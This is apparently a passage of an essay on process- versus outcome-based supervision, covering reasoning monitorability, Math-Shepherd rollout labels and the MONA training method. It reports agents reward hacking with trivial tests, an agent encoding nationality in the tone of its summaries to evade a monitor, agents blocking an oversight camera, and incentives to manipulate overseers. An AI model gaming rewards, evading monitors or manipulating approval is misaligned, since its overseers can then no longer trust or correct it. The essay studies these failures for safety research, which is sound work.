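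Training accidents have since provided a larger test. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning in some of the training for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in how well monitors could read these models' reasoning, but kept its policy against grading reasoning. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos and two other models.

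Redwood Research largely agreed with OpenAI's analysis and said that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The reviewers still worried about rare statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories. If the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader gave it a lower score each time, this would affect 15 trajectories in every million (the review's figure is ten times too high because of an arithmetic error). The general measure of how easily monitors could read the reasoning might not change, but training on a large enough scale could still teach the model to stop mentioning that desire. The reviewers put the chance that the accident had taught the models to leave out such concerning statements at perhaps 3%.

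The danger also depends on how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents models' poor control as reassuring, since a model that can't choose what its reasoning reveals will find it harder to deceive a monitor. But this reassurance may not last. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control of its reasoning, and nobody knew this at its release because the test for it didn't exist yet. OpenAI found in 2026 that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can each increase this control.

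Developers can also influence the reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* describes a method that first trains a model to imitate examples of good reasoning, then uses reinforcement learning to reward only its actions. Because the rewards don't depend on the reasoning, the model gains nothing directly by hiding a plan from a grader. The speaker acknowledges that the examples still put some pressure on the reasoning.

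## Drawing the line by where a label comes from

The line between process and outcome has moved every time someone chose a different output function or step size. It might stay fixed if we drew it by where the information in a label came from. On this view, a label is outcome-based if whoever assigned it used anything that happened after the step, and process-based if they did not.

Suppose the model that counted the café's eggs also does the ordering, and drafts an email asking for 180 eggs. The owner can label the draft by reading it, and approve it because five days at 36 eggs a day comes to 180. Or the owner can send it and label it on the fifth day by whether the eggs ran out. A coach party arriving on the third day could change only the second label, whether the email is called "the process" or "the outcome".

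A process-based label can still involve a prediction. The owner might reject the draft because a festival is coming and 180 eggs probably won't be enough. That prediction uses only what the owner knew before the email went out.

The test for recoverability can't distinguish labels by where they come from. Suppose an overseer reads half a solution and estimates a 75% chance that the model will finish it correctly. A colleague has the model finish it eight times, and it succeeds six times. Both give the label 0.75, and both are estimating the same quantity, which depends only on the model and the text so far. The two labels differ only in how they were produced.

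### Step labels made from results

The colleague's label is a rollout label, the kind Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used in *Math-Shepherd* to grade steps without human graders. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A second model, the completer, continued from each step eight times. The soft label is the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, like the colleague's 0.75. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reached it and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained their reward model on hard labels because they were easier to fit into ordinary language-model training.

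Hard labels are lenient. If a faulty step still leaves the completer a 10% chance of reaching the right answer, at least one of eight continuations will succeed 57% of the time, which is enough for the step to pass. Neither kind of label measures whether a step is valid. When response B crosses out the sixes in 16/64, every continuation starts from 1/4 and nearly all should end there, so the invalid step gets full marks.

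The labels are still useful for training a model to reach right answers. A seven-billion-parameter model rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH when it received a reward after every step. With a single reward at the end of each solution instead, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%. All four results count only final answers, so they don't show whether the reasoning improved.

Fineness and source are separate properties of a label, which gives four combinations:

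| | Judged by reading the work | Taken from what followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One label per step | Human step labels, such as those Lightman and colleagues gathered | Rollout labels, such as those in *Math-Shepherd* |
| One label for the whole | A proof score, such as the 0, 0.5 or 1 from DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier | Test results for a program |

Rollout labels have the form of process labels because they score individual steps, but they are derived from final outcomes. A proof score is the reverse, a single grade for the whole proof that comes from checking its steps. The step rewards implicit in GRPO belong with the rollout labels because they also depend on how responses end. The first halving in response A scored only 1/2 because response C went wrong later.

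### Keeping consequences out of training

Holden Karnofsky gives one argument that a label's source matters for safety, which he got mainly from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022), an imaginary company called Magma tries to train powerful AI safely. One option is to change the task from "accomplish X" to "produce a plan to accomplish X that looks good to humans". The reward then depends on how the plan looks to its readers, not on how well it works.

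Karnofsky argues that rewarding a system for how a person receives its plan leaves it less to manipulate. The system can gain only by influencing one fairly simple event, a person reading and approving the plan. If the reward instead depends on whether X happens, the system can gain by interfering with anything that affects X or its measurement.

Steven Byrnes worked out what the proposal required after a long exchange with Karnofsky. In Byrnes's *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), the procedure runs roughly as follows:

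1. The AI thinks in isolation. It may use a saved copy of the internet, but it can't contact anyone.
2. It proposes one action in the world, such as sending a particular email.
3. On a small share of occasions, people pause the system and judge the proposal before anyone carries it out.
4. Training uses that judgement to adjust only the thinking since the previous action.
5. A person or a simple script carries out the action, and the cycle starts again.

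Under this rule, no training signal comes from letting the system act and observing the consequences. Byrnes's objection about printed plans, which the rule was not meant to answer, still stands because the thinking in the first stage could last five hours with nobody watching.

Stage 3 of the procedure restricts where a label comes from, and stage 4 restricts which parts of the system's behaviour the label can reinforce. Suppose the AI sends its auditor a flattering message on Monday, and the auditor therefore marks Friday's proposal generously. The auditor marks the proposal before anyone acts on it, so the mark satisfies the first restriction. But if training also credited Monday's message with Friday's mark, it would reinforce the flattery.

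### MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called Myopic (short-sighted) Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Farquhar, Lindner and Rohin Shah wrote a post about the paper, and Byrnes asked in the comments whether MONA was the same idea as Karnofsky's. Shah confirmed that it was, and thought the MONA team had got it from Christiano too.

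Let $s_i$ be the state at step $i$, $a_i$ the action and $r$ the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximizes

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right],$$

where $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, can give later rewards less weight. The sum credits the current action with everything it leads to. MONA favours the action that maximizes

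$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The objective no longer includes a sum over later steps, so any foresight in training has to come from the overseer.

An agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it would earn a higher score. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent choosing an action has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An incentive to control something exists when a path of arrows leads from the action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in the objective. Under MONA, no later reward counts, so no such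 path runs through later states.

The theorem concerns what training rewards, and an agent might still do something that training doesn't reward. The moves that look best to the overseer at each step could happen to lead to a harmful result. A model could also acquire long-term goals in some other way and pursue them.

### Tests that nobody could fail

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on tasks where an agent could cheat by using one step to prepare for another, which they call multi-step reward hacking. In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's reward was mainly the share of Gemini's tests that it passed.

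The reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code. Ignoring small penalties for length and formatting, two strategies might compare like this:

| Tests | Reward for writing the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| The same easy test ten times | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with the total, so it favours the easy tests. MONA credits that step with 0.1 either way.

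The ordinary agent did learn to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list, and it scored lower on the measured reward but higher on a separate set of good tests that neither agent had trained on. The reward didn't depend on coverage, so the MONA agent's habit of writing varied tests presumably came from the model's earlier training, and MONA contributed by not training it away.

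### Loans and nationality

In the second task, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. The decision counted as right if the model accepted a Welsh applicant or rejected an English one. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the summary.

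A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that used only cash flow could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The MONA agent came close to that, but the ordinary agent did much better, which shouldn't have been possible without using nationality. Even so, it almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

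The ordinary agent had hidden the information in the tone of its summaries. One applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The agent described her debt-to-income ratio as very low when she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when the researchers changed her to English.

The penalty didn't cause the agent to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still conveyed it through tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

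These experiments are weaker evidence about the source of labels than they might seem, because both agents received the same rewards in each task. The difference came entirely from whether later rewards could reinforce earlier steps, the second of the two restrictions. Shah calls this restriction a "semi-orthogonal axis" to process-based feedback, because a developer can judge every step by reading it and still let later rewards reinforce earlier steps. In the loan task, the ordinary agent cheated even though it received a step label of this kind from a monitor that read its summary.

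### When approval came from rollouts

In another experiment on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues did test the source of the approval. They kept MONA's short-sighted objective but had a frozen model, which training didn't change, read each summary and make a loan decision. The reward for that decision replaced the original approval of the summary. The agent again learned to put nationality into the summary's tone, and the frozen model picked it up without being told to.

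The two objectives show why. If $\pi_0$ is the frozen model's policy, the new approval is

$$r^A(s_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right].$$

Putting this into MONA's objective restores the sum that MONA had removed. The only difference from ordinary reinforcement learning is that the frozen model takes the later steps. The agent can't coordinate with its future self, but it can still learn what influences the frozen model.

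This is the best evidence that it matters where a label comes from. The approval still labeled a single step, and training still applied it only to that step, but cheating returned when the approval was based on what happened after the step. However, the evidence comes from only one two-step task, which the researchers designed to make cheating easy to see.

It also suggests that labeling a proof or a program with rollouts from the middle of a solution will reward whatever leads the completer to a passing result, whether or not a reader would understand why. Farquhar and colleagues do not count such labels as approval, and cite *Math-Shepherd* as an example. The danger is smaller when only a correct answer matters and the answer key is reliable, as in school mathematics.

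### The blocked camera

The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a four-by-four grid. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the game when it detects this. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Each move subtracts 0.01 from the reward and a game lasts at most 50 moves, so the second box is always worth the extra moves.

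MONA's approval came from calculating how well each position would turn out for a player who pushed in only one box. With this approval, the short-sighted agent learned the intended behaviour, while agents that optimized over many moves learned to block the camera. MONA also trained the cheating out of a policy that always cheated at the start.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to this task a year later. In the original team's released results, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, while those trained with MONA cheated 0.0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9%. Heath read these rates from the released files and re-ran only a simpler version of the experiment, so the work confirms the published figures more than it replicates them.

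Heath also replaced the perfect approval with learned approval. One model predicted whether a move belonged to the intended behaviour, another whether it belonged to cheating, and the approval was the difference between their predictions. The best run never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath thinks the agent was undertrained, and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Heath left approval from rollouts to future work, so the result from the loan task still needs an independent test.

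### Predictions that are too good

Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce it, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The right-hand column shows whether anyone has to continue from the step to find the label:

| Source of the approval | Does anyone continue from the step? |
| --- | --- |
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | No |
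| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | No |
| A stronger predictor does this, such as a research team or a prediction market | No |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real | Yes |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Yes |
| The agent finishes the task for real, and the overseer copies ordinary reinforcement learning's calculation | Yes |

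The third row is a problem for anyone who draws the line by source alone. In a prediction market, people bet on what will happen. Suppose traders in the loan task notice that a summary hints at nationality. They will correctly predict a high reward without telling the overseer why, and the overseer will approve the summary. Nobody waited for the loan decision, so the label is process-based, but it rewards the same cheating that the frozen model rewarded.

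The same thing follows from one of the paper's theorems, which shows that MONA can perform well in principle. If the overseer's approval perfectly predicts the future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that earns the maximum reward. But in Camera Dropbox, the maximum reward comes from blocking the camera, so an overseer who perfectly predicted this flawed reward would teach the agent to cheat, even if the overseer never observed any consequences. MONA worked in that game because the overseer's approval reflected what the designers wanted.

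Keeping consequences out of a label is therefore not enough, because the overseer also has to understand why a step seems good and approve of the reason. Waiting for results makes it easy to reward a step for reasons nobody understands, and relying on a sufficiently accurate predictor can have the same effect.

A rule based on where a label comes from also has to specify which outcomes count. Heath's two models judge a move without seeing what follows it, but their training data came from other attempts at the game. Similarly, once Wang and colleagues have trained their reward model on rollout labels, it can score a new step just by reading it. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah exclude step rewards that someone has worked out from outcomes. But human overseers also learn from how earlier projects turned out, and a rule against all such knowledge would leave nobody able to judge anything. The line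 has to fall somewhere between excluding only the next line of the current attempt and excluding everything the judge has ever learned.

### Where a step ends

The definition also depends on what "after the step" means. In the MONA paper, a step ends when a reward arrives or when the environment responds in a way the agent could take into account. A proof written in one go is a single step, however many inferences it contains. If the model sends a draft to Lean, reads the error messages and submits another, it has taken two steps.

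When a task has only one step, there are no later rewards to sum, so MONA without an extra approval term has the same objective as ordinary reinforcement learning. MONA would therefore change nothing for a model that submits a whole proof and receives a score, or for one that submits a whole solution to the egg problem and has its answer checked against a key. The check compares "180" with a number in a list and uses nothing that happened after the response. This standard example of outcome supervision therefore passes the test for a process-based label when the label applies to the whole response. The same verdict is an outcome label for the line "3 × 12 = 36", because the final answer came after that line.

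Cheating can also fall on either side of the line, depending on how the task is divided into steps. If the model in the first experiment wrote its tests and its code in one response, the easy tests would be part of a single-step hack, which MONA does not prevent. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that their agent sometimes found another single-step hack, a function that listed the expected result for each test. They argue that hacks within one step are easier to detect. They advise making each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and that it can't do unacceptable damage.

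Shah would sometimes move the line in the other direction. For an agent that uses a computer, Shah recommends letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action. If the agent clicks on a restaurant's menu when it should be booking a table, the overseer sees the wrong page open and can give the click a low rating. That label uses something that happened just after the action.

This line can also move, but calling a proof "the outcome" isn't enough to move it. To move it, a developer has to change when the environment responds, what the overseer sees, or how many earlier steps a reward applies to, and each of these changes the training itself.

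### Reading a proof and running a program

Checking a proof needs only its text, while testing a program means running it after the model has finished writing. This seems to put the two checks on opposite sides of the line, as in the table of four combinations.

For simple programs, the difference is slight. A reader could work through the leap-year function by hand for 2023, 2024 and 2000 and get the same result as the test suite, so running the function only saves effort. Lean also executes the tactics before its kernel checks the detailed proof.

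The difference matters when a program can affect whatever is measuring it. Karnofsky's example is code that corrupts the development environment so that the code seems to have performed better than it did. Someone who only reads the code can miss the tampering, but the tampering can't change what they are reading. A test runs the code, so the tampering may change the result. By this reasoning, test results from a securely isolated function belong closer to the proof score than the table suggests, while results from an agent with access to its own tests belong firmly on the other side of the line.

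### Approval is a consequence too

An overseer can approve a step only after reading it, so approval is a consequence of the step. Karnofsky's proposal exempts this one consequence from the ban. Under the revised task, "produce a plan that looks good to humans", approval is the outcome the system is supposed to achieve.

The exemption leaves room for manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent has an incentive to manipulate the source of its approval, for example by making a human rater think an action will have good results. Byrnes expects the explanations attached to proposals to become more elaborate over time and then turn into subtle manipulation, or even false claims, where auditors can't check. A familiar example is a proof whose confident wording hides a gap.

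Byrnes still accepts Karnofsky's argument that this is the less dangerous kind of manipulation. A system that learns to make its suggestions look better than they are has learned to influence its score, whereas one rewarded for results may also learn to gain money, access or influence, because these help with almost any task. Byrnes agrees that the proposal would stop training from gradually reinforcing such behaviour, but not that it would prevent a system from developing dangerous goals in other ways.

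### What it costs

MONA agents will usually earn less of the measured reward than ordinary agents because they don't optimize total reward. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this loss with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer who approved moves in advance would probably have rated it poorly, so MONA would have had great difficulty learning it.

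The loss in performance is limited. If the approval correctly predicts how well an expert would do from each position, the paper proves that a perfectly optimized MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. It could do better, so MONA isn't restricted to imitation. The researchers consider the loss worthwhile for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, when reward hacking was still fairly easy to detect and correct.

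Byrnes expects a much greater loss of capability, perhaps so great that a powerful system trained this way couldn't do anything significant. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature was used to temper its steel. The question might be vital, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell it from a million similar questions that would achieve nothing. To judge it, the auditor might have to repeat much of the work. Byrnes has a particular kind of future AI in mind, and warns that the estimate may not apply to language models.

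Proofs may avoid much of this problem. A grader can check that a strange lemma follows from the earlier lines without having foreseen its use, and a complete proof shows what the lemma is for. The problem returns if the overseer has to approve each lemma as the model writes it. The overseer could then mark down a lemma whose use becomes clear only forty lines later, for the same reason as Move 37.
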